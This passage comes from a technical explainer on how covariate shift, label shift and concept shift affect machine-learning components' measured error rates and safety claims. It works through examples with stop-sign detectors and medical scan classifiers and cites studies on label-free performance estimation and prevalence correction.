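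| Less active users become more common | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting was almost exact for the change in population, but after the failed join it did worse than making no correction. When both changes occurred, neither method did better than assuming nothing had changed. Leest and colleagues propose recording when and where faults occur, reproducing them on labelled data, and weighting only on variables that the faults have not affected. For a camera, reproducing the fault would mean applying the observed blur to labelled test pictures and running the component again. The original labels still describe the scene, so the result would include the signs that the blur has hidden.

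### Estimating performance without labels

Importance weighting is a method for estimating a model's performance from unlabelled deployment data. Many other such methods use the model's confidence scores. Calibrated scores match the model's accuracy, so that it is right on, for example, 80% of the inputs to which it gives a confidence of 0.8. The average of calibrated scores over the deployment inputs therefore estimates the model's accuracy on them. But scores calibrated on test data usually lose their calibration under covariate shift.

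Białek and colleagues' method, Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation (PAPE), uses density ratios to recalibrate the scores for the deployment distribution and then averages them. They evaluated it on US census data from all 50 states, using five prediction tasks and five kinds of model. They trained the models on data for 2015, gave the estimation methods labelled data for 2016, and tested the estimates on data for 2017 and 2018. After exclusions, the evaluation included 959 combinations of dataset and model, and 36,557 batches of 2,000 people. The table gives the average estimation error in standard errors, where one standard error is the typical chance variation between batches of that size.

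| Method | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the earlier figure still holds | 1.62 | 2.53 |
| Calibrated confidence, without weights | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.90 |

If performance had not changed, chance would have produced an error of about 0.8 in the first row, so PAPE came close to the best possible result. For a model that is right 80% of the time, one standard error is about 0.9 percentage points. PAPE's advantage over importance weighting is small, and most of PAPE's developers work for NannyML, a company that sells monitoring software. The developers also compare the variance of the two methods mathematically, but they assume that the importance-weighted items are drawn from the deployment distribution. The labelled items actually come from the test distribution, so the comparison doesn't establish which method is more precise.

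They also tried eight datasets from TableShift, a benchmark whose shifts need not be covariate shifts. PAPE still did best, but its average error in estimating accuracy rose to 1.52 standard errors. They state that the method fails under concept shift or without overlap, and that it works best with few input variables. The census records are much easier in this last respect than camera images, because they are tables with far fewer input variables.

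Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, tested their tool MOVAL on three image classification tasks under 197 shifts, including artificially corrupted photographs and pictures of skin lesions from other institutions. MOVAL calibrates confidence separately for each class, because models tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. Calibrating by class reduced the error in estimated accuracy from 6.64 to 5.81 percentage points, averaged over four existing methods. For the best of the four, the error fell from 4.45 to 2.93 points.

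Estimates of sensitivity were much worse, with an average error of 14.96 points even after calibration by class. Sensitivity is often the more important figure for safety because it measures the share of true cases the model finds. Accuracy estimates were also poor when the deployment data contained only the two rarest classes, with an average error of still 21.7 points. That is a change in class shares and not a pure covariate shift, but a hospital without labels may be unable to tell the two apart, as in the X-ray example.

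Other trials also had mixed results. In *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) used synthetic data to control the covariate shift exactly. Averaging the model's confidence often beat more complex methods, but the best method depended heavily on the case. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports that most estimates from its transport-based method were off by less than 0.1, or 10 percentage points of error rate.

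Readers also need to check how an evaluation defines covariate shift. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes it as a shift in which the set of possible classes stays the same. This condition is much weaker than requiring P(y|x) to stay the same, and the blurred stop signs would satisfy it.

Estimates with an average error of about one percentage point might alert a manufacturer to a large change, such as the rise in the stop-sign component's miss rate from 1.5% to 3.5%, provided that P(y|x) had stayed the same. They could not support a claim that the component misses at most 0.1% of signs, because their average error would be about ten times the claimed rate.

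## Label shift and the accuracy figures that carry over

Covariate shift can change almost every summary figure in a test report, but pure label shift leaves some of them unchanged. Take a component that flags scans showing a disease, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 (both invented). Its sensitivity is the probability that it flags a scan from a patient with the disease:

P(flag|disease) = Σ P(flag|x) · P(x|disease), summed over scans x.

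The first factor depends only on the component, and the second stays the same under label shift by definition. Sensitivity therefore stays at 0.90 however common the disease becomes. The same calculation for patients without the disease shows that specificity stays at 0.95. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) proves the result for any fixed classifier and any number of classes.

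The binomial bound on the miss rate also carries over, because it uses only true cases. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, does too. All of this assumes that developers don't change the component or its alarm threshold.

### Figures that depend on prevalence

Predictive values mix the two classes, so they depend on prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease. If π is the prevalence,

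positive predictive value = 0.90π / [0.90π + 0.05(1 − π)].

The table applies this formula, and the corresponding ones for the other figures, to 100,000 uses of the component.

| | 50% prevalence | 10% prevalence | 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 50,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Cases found | 45,000 | 9,000 | 900 |
| Cases missed | 5,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| False alarms | 2,500 | 4,500 | 4,950 |
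| Positive predictive value | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Negative predictive value | 0.905 | 0.988 | 0.999 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.925 | 0.945 | 0.950 |

Nearly every alarm is correct at 50% prevalence, but at 1% false alarms outnumber true ones by more than five to one. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* gives a similar example, in which a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a positive predictive value of 82% at 50% prevalence and 19% at 5%.

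Overall accuracy rises slightly as the disease becomes rarer, because the component is better at recognising healthy patients than sick ones. But overall accuracy is a poor guide to safety at low prevalence. At 1% prevalence, a component that never raised an alarm would miss every case and still be 99% accurate.

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured these effects on 30 medical image classification tasks. They tested neural networks on test sets with equal class shares, then on test sets in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. The unadjusted networks' accuracy differed between the two kinds of test set by up to 0.18, and their F1 score by up to 0.46. Balanced accuracy did not depend on the class shares, as follows from its definition.

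A test set with equal class shares is still useful for measuring sensitivity. A random sample of 1,000 patients at 1% prevalence would contain about ten cases, far too few for a reliable estimate. Adding more cases improves the estimate, provided developers choose them without regard to how the scans look. Developers go wrong only if they report the test set's predictive value or accuracy as the performance to expect in use.

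### Targets per case, per alarm and per hour

Whether a safety target still holds under label shift therefore depends on its denominator. "The component misses at most 10% of cases" is a target per case, and label shift does not affect it. "At least 90% of alarms are correct" is a target per alarm, which the component meets in a test at 50% prevalence but falls far short of in a clinic at 10%. Low predictive value can itself be a safety problem, if doctors begin to ignore the alarms or a vehicle brakes hard for no reason.

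Targets per hour also need to account for how often the component meets a case:

missed cases per hour = inputs per hour × π × (1 − sensitivity).

A stop-sign component that misses 0.1% of signs will miss one every 1,000 hours on roads with one sign an hour, and one every 100 hours on roads with ten an hour. A test on pictures of stop signs supports only the 0.1% figure. The number of signs per hour has to come from evidence about the roads.

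The worst-case prevalence depends on the target. Missed cases per use increase with prevalence, so an author can support a limit on them by assuming the highest plausible prevalence. If the target limits the share of alarms that are false, the author should assume the lowest. For a device that rules out disease, the author should assume the highest, because the share of unflagged patients who have the disease rises from about one in 940 at 1% prevalence to one in 87 at 10%.

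The benefit of a more sensitive test also depends on prevalence. *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes* (Bentley, Catanzaro and Ganiats, 2012) compares two tests for latent tuberculosis with sensitivities of 81% and 88%. Per 100,000 people, the more sensitive test would find 700 more cases at 10% prevalence but only 70 more at 1%.

### Adjusting the scores

When the new prevalence is known, for example from medical records, anyone can recalculate the predictive values from the formula above. Many components also output a score, such as a probability of disease, which needs adjusting too. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives the standard rule, which follows from Bayes' theorem. The rule multiplies the score for each class by the ratio of that class's new share to its old share,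 then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a component calibrated at 50% prevalence gives a scan a score of 0.80, and the prevalence in use is 10%. The ratio is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for disease and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for no disease, so the new score is

(0.80 × 0.2) / (0.80 × 0.2 + 0.20 × 1.8) = 0.16 / 0.52 ≈ 0.31.

If the component flags every scan with a score of at least 0.5, it flags this one before the adjustment but not after. An adjusted score of 0.5 corresponds to an original score of 0.9, so the adjustment raises the alarm threshold. Sensitivity therefore cannot rise, and specificity cannot fall. The sensitivity in the original test report no longer applies, but developers can measure the new one on the same test set because P(x|y) has not changed.

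The adjustment reduces the total number of errors, which is the right aim only if a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad. Godau and colleagues recommend choosing the decision with the lowest expected loss. If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the component should flag any scan with an adjusted score of at least 0.1, so it again flags the scan that scores 0.31. Of the 53 publications they examined that used the same datasets as their study, only one explicitly mentioned recalibration.

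### Estimating the new prevalence without labels

Often nobody knows the new prevalence. The share of scans that the component flags is not a good substitute, because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed cases. But if sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same, developers can work back from the flagged share to the prevalence:

1. Measure sensitivity and specificity on labelled data that played no part in training. Here they are 0.90 and 0.95.
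2. Run the component on unlabelled scans from the hospital and count the flags. Suppose it flags 1,350 of 10,000, or 13.5%.
3. Write the flagged share as true alarms plus false alarms: 0.135 = 0.90π + 0.05(1 − π).
4. Solve for the prevalence: π = (0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 10%.
5. Use this prevalence to recalculate the predictive values and adjust the scores.

With more than two classes, the third step becomes a set of linear equations, one for each possible output. Their coefficients form the confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each output for each true class. Lipton and colleagues call their version of the method Black Box Shift Estimation, because it needs only the component's outputs. They list three conditions:

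- P(x|y) is the same in use as in the labelled data.
- Every class that occurs in use also occurs in the labelled data.
- The confusion matrix is invertible. With two classes, this means that the component must flag cases and non-cases at different rates.

Implementations can easily confuse two forms of the matrix. Lipton and colleagues use joint probabilities, such as the share of all test items that are both flagged and true cases, and solve for the ratio of new to old class shares. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes the same joint matrix but treats the solution as the new class shares. For the example above, with a test set at 50% prevalence, this method would return shares of 20% for disease and 180% for no disease. These are the ratios 0.2 and 1.8, and multiplying each by the old share of 50% gives the correct 10%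 and 90%.

Saerens and colleagues propose another method, based on the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, that uses the component's scores instead of its flags. It starts with the old class shares, adjusts every score using Bayes' rule, and takes the average adjusted score for each class as the new estimate of that class's share. It repeats the adjustment with the new shares until they stop changing. In their first experiment, five rounds were always enough. The method needs scores that are close to the true probabilities and enough new data to estimate the shares.

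They compared the two methods on one artificial dataset and three medical ones. They trained each network on data containing equal numbers of each class, then tested it on data in which one class was much rarer.

| Dataset | True share | EM estimate | Confusion-matrix estimate | Accuracy, unadjusted | Accuracy, adjusted by EM | Accuracy, adjusted with true share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% | 90.1% | 93.6% | 94.0% |
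| Diabetes | 20% | 24.8% | 31.3% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
| Breast cancer | 20% | 18.0% | 26.2% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.6% |
| Liver disorders | 20% | 24.6% | 21.5% | 68.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% |

Adjusting by EM recovered most of the available gain in accuracy on every dataset except breast cancer, where there was little to gain. EM did less well at estimating the class shares. Using its estimate of 14.7% in a safety case, instead of the true 10%, would raise the example component's calculated positive predictive value from the correct 67% to 76%.

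The confusion-matrix estimates may be poor partly because Saerens and colleagues calculated the matrix on the training data, where a network usually makes fewer errors than on new data. A network that is right about 90% of the time on both classes on new data flags 18% of inputs when the true share is 10%. If it made almost no errors on the training data, the method would estimate the share at about 18%, close to the 18.1% in the table. Lipton and colleagues avoid this problem by using held-out data.

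Even with held-out data, the estimate is unreliable when the disease is rare. At 1% prevalence, the example component flags 5.85% of scans, and most of those flags are false alarms. If its specificity is really 0.94 but developers believe it is 0.95, they will estimate a prevalence of 2.2%. If they measure specificity on 1,000 healthy patients, the estimated prevalence is uncertain by about 1.6 percentage points either way. That is more than the true prevalence, so the estimate can be negative. Lipton and colleagues replace negative class weights with zero when they retrain a classifier, which removes the impossible values but adds no information about the rare class.

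A weak component makes the prevalence estimate less reliable, because the fourth step divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1. This divisor is 0.85 for the example component. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.60, it would be 0.20, and any error in the flagged share would produce an error five times as large in the estimated prevalence.

### When the premise is false

The method attributes every change in the flagged share to a change in prevalence. Suppose a hospital replaces its scanner and the component's specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.90, while prevalence stays at 1%. The flagged share rises to 10.8%, and the method estimates prevalence at 6.8%. Developers who trusted that estimate would report a positive predictive value of 57%, when the true value is 8%. Roschewitz and colleagues note the converse problem, that harmonising images from different scanners can correct for a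 change of scanner but not for a change in prevalence.

Lipton and colleagues suggest a check like the one in Roschewitz and colleagues' method, which tests for differences that remain after matching the class proportions. The new scanner might well fail this check. But the check is unlikely to detect changes confined to a rare class, which can affect the miss rate most.

Severity is the usual example. Suppose a component finds 80% of mild cases and 98% of severe ones.

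- If 40% of cases are mild and 60% severe, its sensitivity is 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.98 = 0.91.
- If 80% are mild and 20% severe, its sensitivity is 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.84.

The miss rate rises from 9.2% to 16.4%, although the component performs as well as before on each kind of case. Doctors call this a spectrum effect. P(x|y) has changed because the scans of sick patients now show milder disease, so this is not a pure label shift even if prevalence has also changed. The same effect can occur with stop signs, because a component may find nearly all the large, close ones and miss many that are small or half hidden by branches.

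If the component has a specificity of 0.95 and the prevalence is 1%, the change in severity lowers the flagged share only from 5.86% to 5.79%. Developers would need several hundred thousand unlabelled scans to tell that difference from chance, and they could still mistake it for a slight fall in prevalence.

If the test report gives sensitivity separately for mild and severe cases, both figures can still be used after this change, and only the mix of cases needs updating. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier in the presence of concept drift* extends this idea to unlabelled subclasses. Its algorithm assumes that each class consists of several hidden subclasses and that only their shares change, then estimates the new shares from unlabelled data. This assumption is weaker than ordinary label shift, but it still requires each subclass to look the same as before.

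Spectrum effects also occur among people without the disease. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a startup that developed a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the startup used blood from university students instead. A classifier could separate the sick men from the students almost perfectly, but the two groups also differed in age, hormone levels, diet and much else. Specificity measured on the students would be a poor guide to the test's specificity in healthy men of 70.

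### Evidence from medical tests

Textbooks commonly teach that sensitivity and specificity do not depend on prevalence. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises readers to treat them as "inherently stable" and leaves the exceptions aside as an advanced topic. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* adds the condition that settings and study populations must be similar.

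*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains why the condition often fails. Many diseases, such as diabetes, are a matter of degree. Doctors diagnose diabetes when blood glucose exceeds a threshold, and a test with some measurement error mostly misclassifies people near that threshold. When the whole population has lower glucose, fewer people have diabetes, and those who do tend to lie closer to the threshold, so the test misses a larger share of them. Most healthy people also lie further below the threshold, so the test raises fewer false alarms. In the paper's simulations of this case, sensitivity and specificity each varied by about 30% as prevalence changed.

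Their hypothetical example of a doctor choosing a test for bacterial infection shows how much this can matter. One study compared hospital patients who had infections with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and found a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each. Another tested people in the general population and found 72% and 92%. At the 10% prevalence among the doctor's own patients, the positive predictive value is 78% with the first study's figures and 50% with the second's, even though both calculations correct properly for prevalence. The estimated share of infections missed differs even more, at 3% and 28%.

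Real tests show similar variation. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which found that prevalence was significantly associated with sensitivity or specificity. On average, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each point that prevalence rose. Some differences were far larger. In studies of CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung, estimated sensitivity was 69% at a prevalence of 25% and 98% at a prevalence of 82%, while estimated specificity fell from 97% to 58%.

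Those meta-analyses covered 416 studies and showed no consistent trend in sensitivity. In a collection of 6,909 studies, however, sensitivity rose with prevalence and specificity fell. Compared with the quarter of studies with the lowest prevalence, the quarter with the highest had 1.47 times the odds of detecting a true case and 0.47 times the odds of correctly ruling out a non-case.

These odds ratios suggest roughly how a device's accuracy changes when it moves from a specialist clinic to general screening. If its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity 0.95 in the high-prevalence setting, they would become about 0.86 and 0.98 in the low-prevalence one. The device would miss 14% of cases instead of 10%, but would raise only about half as many false alarms per healthy person. An author who assumed pure label shift would underestimate the misses and overestimate the false alarms. The odds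 ratios are averages over very different tests, so they cannot be used to correct the figures for any particular device.

Measured accuracy can vary with prevalence without prevalence being the cause. A specialist clinic has more sick patients because other doctors refer likely cases to it, and those referrals also bring in more advanced disease. Lipton and colleagues point out that neither label shift nor covariate shift holds exactly when an unobserved variable affects both x and y, and how patients reach a clinic is such a variable. Imperfect reference diagnoses can also make measured accuracy vary with prevalence.

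Some tests seem to be about equally accurate at different prevalences. *Accuracy of Xpert Clostridium difficile assay for the diagnosis of Clostridium difficile infection*, a meta-analysis of a test for a bacterial gut infection, found a sensitivity of 0.99 and specificity of 0.96 in studies with prevalence below 15%, and 0.97 and 0.95 in studies with higher prevalence. A test this accurate leaves little room for a spectrum effect. But results varied considerably among the studies within each group, so similar averages don't guarantee the same sensitivity at a new hospital.

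It therefore matters why prevalence differs. If developers drew extra cases at random for the test set, P(x|y) has stayed the same and the sensitivity carries over. If the difference comes from a different hospital, referral system or country, the patients within each class may differ too.

Experiments on AI classifiers have mostly studied the easier problem, in which P(x|y) stays the same. Godau and colleagues, Lipton and colleagues, and Saerens and colleagues all created their shifts by selecting items by class from existing datasets, which keeps P(x|y) constant apart from chance. Their results show how well the corrections work under that condition, but not how often hospitals meet it. Godau and colleagues set aside changes in how a disease appears and how scanners record it, and call validation on data from the new environment "indispensable". Medical AI still falls short even on the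 easier problem. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which covers a competition to detect early cancer in the oesophagus, describes prevalence shift as a problem that common development workflows do not address sufficiently.

Validation in the new environment takes a lot of work when cases are rare. The easiest check is to follow up the flagged patients, who will usually get further tests anyway. But this measures positive predictive value, which changes little when severity changes. In the example at 1% prevalence, it falls only from 15.5% to 14.4% while the miss rate nearly doubles. To find the missed cases, doctors would have to examine patients whom the component did not flag. Among 20,000 of these patients, they would expect to find about 20 missed cases with the original mix of severity and about 35 with the milder one.

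## Concept shift

Concept shift is a change in P(y|x) that a change in class proportions cannot explain. It can make previously correct outputs wrong, even when the inputs look exactly as they did in the test.

With two classes, the odds that input x is a case are P(y = 1|x) / P(y = 0|x). A change in class shares multiplies these odds by the same factor for every x, which is the new overall odds of a case divided by the old. A change in P(y|x) that doesn't follow this rule is concept shift.

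*Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2023) used claims, mostly from Pennsylvania and New Jersey, to predict what would happen to patients in the next three months. In 2019 the share of patients receiving an inpatient consultation fell from 0.52% to 0.35%. In 2016 the share receiving nursing care rose from 0.35% to 0.89%. The last column of the table applies the odds rule to these overall changes.

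| Group and outcome | Before | After | Expected from class shares alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure: inpatient consultation | 7.5% | 1.8% | 5.2% |
| Coronary atherosclerosis: inpatient consultation | 3.5% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Recent discharge from a nursing facility: nursing care | 16% | 55% | 33% |

P(y|x) changed much more in all three groups than a general rise or fall would explain. Ji and colleagues suggest that it changed for the consultations because Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, had stopped paying for them.

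### Sources of concept shift

P(y|x) can change for four main reasons, and only some of them also change the inputs.

| Source | Example | Do the inputs change? |
|---|---|---|
| The relation between input and outcome changes in the world | Medicare stops paying for consultations | No, if the same kinds of patients keep arriving |
| The definition of the label changes | A medical body lowers the blood-glucose threshold for diabetes | No |
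| The definition of the label changes | An authority redesigns the stop sign | Yes, as the new signs go up |
| Labellers apply the definition differently | New annotators begin to mark half-hidden signs as stop signs | No |
| A variable missing from the inputs changes | An income model moves to a place where fewer people speak English | Often, because recorded variables change with it |

The redesigned sign is only partly an example of concept shift. Pictures of the new design are mainly a case of covariate shift without overlap, because the test set contained none, and a check on the inputs may detect them. Concept shift affects the old signs if they lose their legal force while still standing at the roadside.

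A label's definition can also change without anyone intending it. Ji and colleagues predicted low results on a kidney test, the estimated glomerular filtration rate, which laboratories calculate with a formula. Between 2017 and 2018, laboratories switched formulas and recorded the results under different codes. A model from 2017 could correctly predict poor kidney function and still be marked wrong, because the low result no longer appeared under the old code. Merging six codes into one outcome fixed this, and the 2017 and 2018 models then performed about equally well on 2018 data. This is concept shift, because the same patient now had a different correct output, though Ji and colleagues call it label shift because the frequency of each recorded outcome changed.

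When annotators change how they label, P(y|x) changes only if y is defined as their label. The measured failure rate changes, but the road is as dangerous as before. If a manufacturer's measured rate jumps after it hires new annotators, it should have the old and new annotators label the same pictures before it alters the component.

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) traced one shift to a missing variable. They trained a model on Californian census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then applied it in Puerto Rico, where its accuracy was 10.3 percentage points lower. P(y|x) differed most for college-educated people in fields such as management and education, whose pay might depend on their English. The dataset did not include English proficiency, and adding it from the original census survey reduced the drop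 to 2.1 points. Adding it made no significant difference in South Dakota, so finding the missing variable for one place may not help in another.

### Why tests on inputs cannot detect it

A test on inputs takes n unlabelled inputs and either raises an alarm or does not. Its probability of raising one is

P(alarm) = Σ P(x₁, …, xₙ) · alarm(x₁, …, xₙ),

summed over all possible samples, where alarm(…) is 1 or 0. The correct outputs do not appear in this expression. Under pure concept shift the inputs have the same distribution as before, so the test raises an alarm exactly as often as it would if nothing had changed. If developers set it to give a false alarm 5% of the time, it "detects" concept shift 5% of the time.

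Tests on the component's outputs or confidence scores do no better, because a fixed component computes these from x alone. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) similarly proves that, for models that rank company shares, no way of combining their predicted-error scores beats chance. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports exactly zero change in every monitoring measure under pure concept shift. That result follows from the algebra, so it mainly confirms that the software works. Importance weighting fails for the same reason, since the density ratio is 1 everywhere and the method returns the old error rate.

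Input tests can raise an alarm when concept shift comes with a change in the inputs, a combination that *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) calls "mixture drift". But they respond to the change in P(x), and would do so even if P(y|x) had stayed the same. A lack of alarms is therefore reassuring only if there is reason to think that any concept shift would also change the inputs.

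*Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) describes a partial exception for gradual changes. If the inputs of two classes form two clusters that slowly trade places, the inputs at the end look like those at the start, so comparing them doesn't reveal the exchange. A method that follows the clusters in between may be able to trace it, but has to assume that each cluster keeps its class as it moves. This doesn't work for an abrupt change, such as a law that takes effect at midnight, because there is no gradual movement to follow.

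### A change affecting 2% of inputs

Suppose the stop-sign component is wrong on 1% of the test pictures. A new law then makes an existing sign count as a stop sign. This sign appears in 2% of pictures, and the component reports "no stop sign" for all of them, which was correct before the law. The law doesn't change P(x), but it raises the error rate from 1% to 3%.

The miss rate rises much more, because all the new errors are missed stop signs. If 10% of pictures contained a stop sign before the law and the component missed 0.1% of those, then every 100 pictures now contain 12 stop signs, of which it misses 2.01 on average, or about 17%.

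Developers need fresh labels to measure concept shift. Suppose a new law changes the correct labels of 2% of pictures, raising a model's error rate from 1% to 3%. A random sample of n pictures includes at least one changed picture with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which reaches 95% at n = 149. But developers can't tell from the results whether the law caused an error, and a sample of 149 has a 78% chance of containing at least one error even without the law. To have a 95% chance of detecting the rise and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, they need about 520 labelled pictures and should raise the alarm at ten or more errors.

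Relabelling old test pictures under the current rules can take less work. Comparing the old and new labels reveals a change whether or not the component gets the picture wrong, so 149 pictures would be enough if annotators were perfectly consistent. The annotators have to know about the new law, and the method works only where the picture and the rules for reading it determine the label. It can't reveal that Medicare has changed its payments, because last year's patients had their outcomes under the old payments and relabelling can't show what would have happened under the new ones.

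### What reweighting and fresh labels restore

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the drawbacks of such corrections in *Available Guardrails*. They studied gates, which pass on a model's output if it seems reliable enough and otherwise abstain, for example by referring the case to a person. A gate's precision is the share of passed outputs that are correct, and its coverage is the share of inputs for which it passes an output. They certified a gate if a binomial bound on labelled data put its error rate at no more than 10%, which means a precision of at least 0.90.

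Eleven simulated scenarios tested what happens when the distribution changes after certification. They used CLINC150, a dataset of user requests that a model sorts by intent. Some requests are out of scope, meaning they fit none of the model's categories. There were 30 repetitions for each of five trained models.

Some scenarios changed only the class shares, by adding out-of-scope requests. When these made up 30% of the total, compared with 6.25% in the original evaluation pool, the uncorrected gate's precision fell to 0.753. Other scenarios changed only P(y|x), by counting a fraction of the model's correct, high-confidence answers as errors.

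| Simulated shift | Correction | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweighting with known class shares | 0.935 | 0.455 |
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweighting with estimated ratios | 0.867 | 0.687 |
| 5% of confident correct answers become errors | New certificate from fresh labels | 0.913 | 0.517 |
| 10% of confident correct answers become errors | New certificate from fresh labels | No certificate | 0 |

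Reweighting with known class shares brought precision back above the target, but the gate then answered fewer than half of the requests. Reweighting with estimated ratios let the gate answer more requests, but precision was below the target.

Reweighting could not correct the change in P(y|x). Fresh labels restored the target at 5% severity by roughly halving coverage, but at 10% no repetition produced a certificate. This failure is probably because the gate selects by confidence and the new errors are among the most confident answers, so a stricter threshold does not remove them. If 10% of the confident answers are wrong, the error rate is already at the permitted limit. Certification requires many more labels well before that point. In another of Priye and colleagues' calculations, a gate must certify fifty groups separately, with an 80% chance of certifying each. It needs 450 labelled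 examples per group if its true error rate is 5%, and 13,407 if it is 9%.

They also tested a monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic and checked two signals at 40 points. Within 2,000 probes, it detected a 2.5% change in P(y|x) only 11.3% of the time. If each probe is one request, the monitor had about 100 labels, and the shift would have changed two or three of them. The monitor also had to correct for repeated checking, which makes each check less sensitive.

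The simulation places every new error where the model is most confident, which makes it a hard test for a gate. A real change might mostly affect uncertain inputs, on which the gate would often abstain anyway. The precision figures exclude repetitions in which the gate abstained on every input, but the coverage figures include them.

### How common it is

The best-known measurements come from tables of social and economic data, not from cameras or scanners. Liu and colleagues built a benchmark called WhyShift from US census data and records of road accidents and taxi journeys. They examined 169 pairs of datasets, mostly from different states or cities, in which a model lost more than 8 percentage points of accuracy between one and the other. They divided each loss into a part due to P(x) and a part due to P(y|x) by comparing the two datasets on the kinds of input that occur in both. In 87.2%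 of the pairs, P(y|x) accounted for more than half of the loss. (Their introduction gives the figure as 80%.)

The percentage covers only pairs with large losses, so it does not measure how often P(y|x) changes when a model is moved to a new setting. It also counts changes in P(y|x) caused only by changes in class shares. Shifts over time also looked different. A model predicting who has public health insurance in New York lost 6.4 points between 2010 and 2017, and changes in P(y|x) accounted for only 13% of that loss.

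An expanded version from August 2025, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* by Wang, Liu and colleagues, covers eight datasets and 172 pairs. Changes in P(y|x) are still the most common type of shift, and algorithms designed to withstand shift did no better than ordinary ones. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) found that two leading models for tabular data were less accurate on datasets with concept shift than on those with covariate shift, though the datasets may also differ in difficulty.

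Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, tested how much a few new labels help, using 7,650 combinations of US state pairs and prediction tasks. They turned each person's record into text, passed it through a language model, and trained a small network on the resulting embeddings. Adjusting the network with 32 labelled people from the new state improved predictions of public insurance coverage by 1.2 points on average, and by 5.4 points in the 500 worst cases. A sample this small can improve a model but hardly supports a safety figure, because even with no errors on 32 labels, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 9%.

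Liu and colleagues expect concept shift to be rarer in images, because people label images by looking at them and the pixels usually contain the information they need. This is plausible when y is the annotators' label, but less so when y is a biopsy result or the presence of a stop sign hidden behind a lorry, because the image then leaves out something that determines y.

Ji and colleagues compared 242 health care outcomes from year to year, which gave 1,010 tasks. They counted a task as shifted if a model trained on the current year's data did significantly better on that year than a model trained on the year before. By this measure, 98 tasks (9.7%) shifted in the whole population, 62 of them in 2020, during the pandemic, and 93.0% of tasks shifted in at least one subgroup that their algorithm found. These figures cover every type of shift, and they measure whether retraining would help,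 while a safety case depends on whether the old failure rate still holds. If an outcome becomes harder for any model to predict, the old rate no longer holds, but the task does not count as shifted.

### Late labels

Fresh labels often come late or not at all. *STUDD* (2021) criticises most detection methods for assuming that labels are available immediately after each prediction. *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (2020) suggests monitoring the inputs for early signs of shift while waiting for labels, but this can't detect pure concept shift.

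Suppose a hospital uses a component on 100 patients a day and learns the outcomes for ten of each day's patients 90 days later. The correct output then changes for 2% of patients, with the same error rates as in the stop-sign example. The first labels that reflect the change arrive after 90 days, and collecting 520 of them takes another 52 days. By then the component has made about 284 additional errors. Following up more patients would shorten the 52 days but not the 90.

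The first labels to arrive may also be unrepresentative. If the component predicts death within 90 days, a death in the first week provides a label immediately, but survival takes the full 90 days to confirm. A hospital that calculated the component's error rate from all the outcomes known so far would therefore be using a sample with too high a proportion of deaths.

### Outcomes altered by acting on the output

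People can also change an outcome by acting on a prediction of it, which *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) calls outcome performativity. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of a bank whose prediction of a client's creditworthiness determines the client's interest rate, which changes the client's finances. A higher rate could make default more likely, which would make the bank's pessimistic predictions look more accurate than they were.

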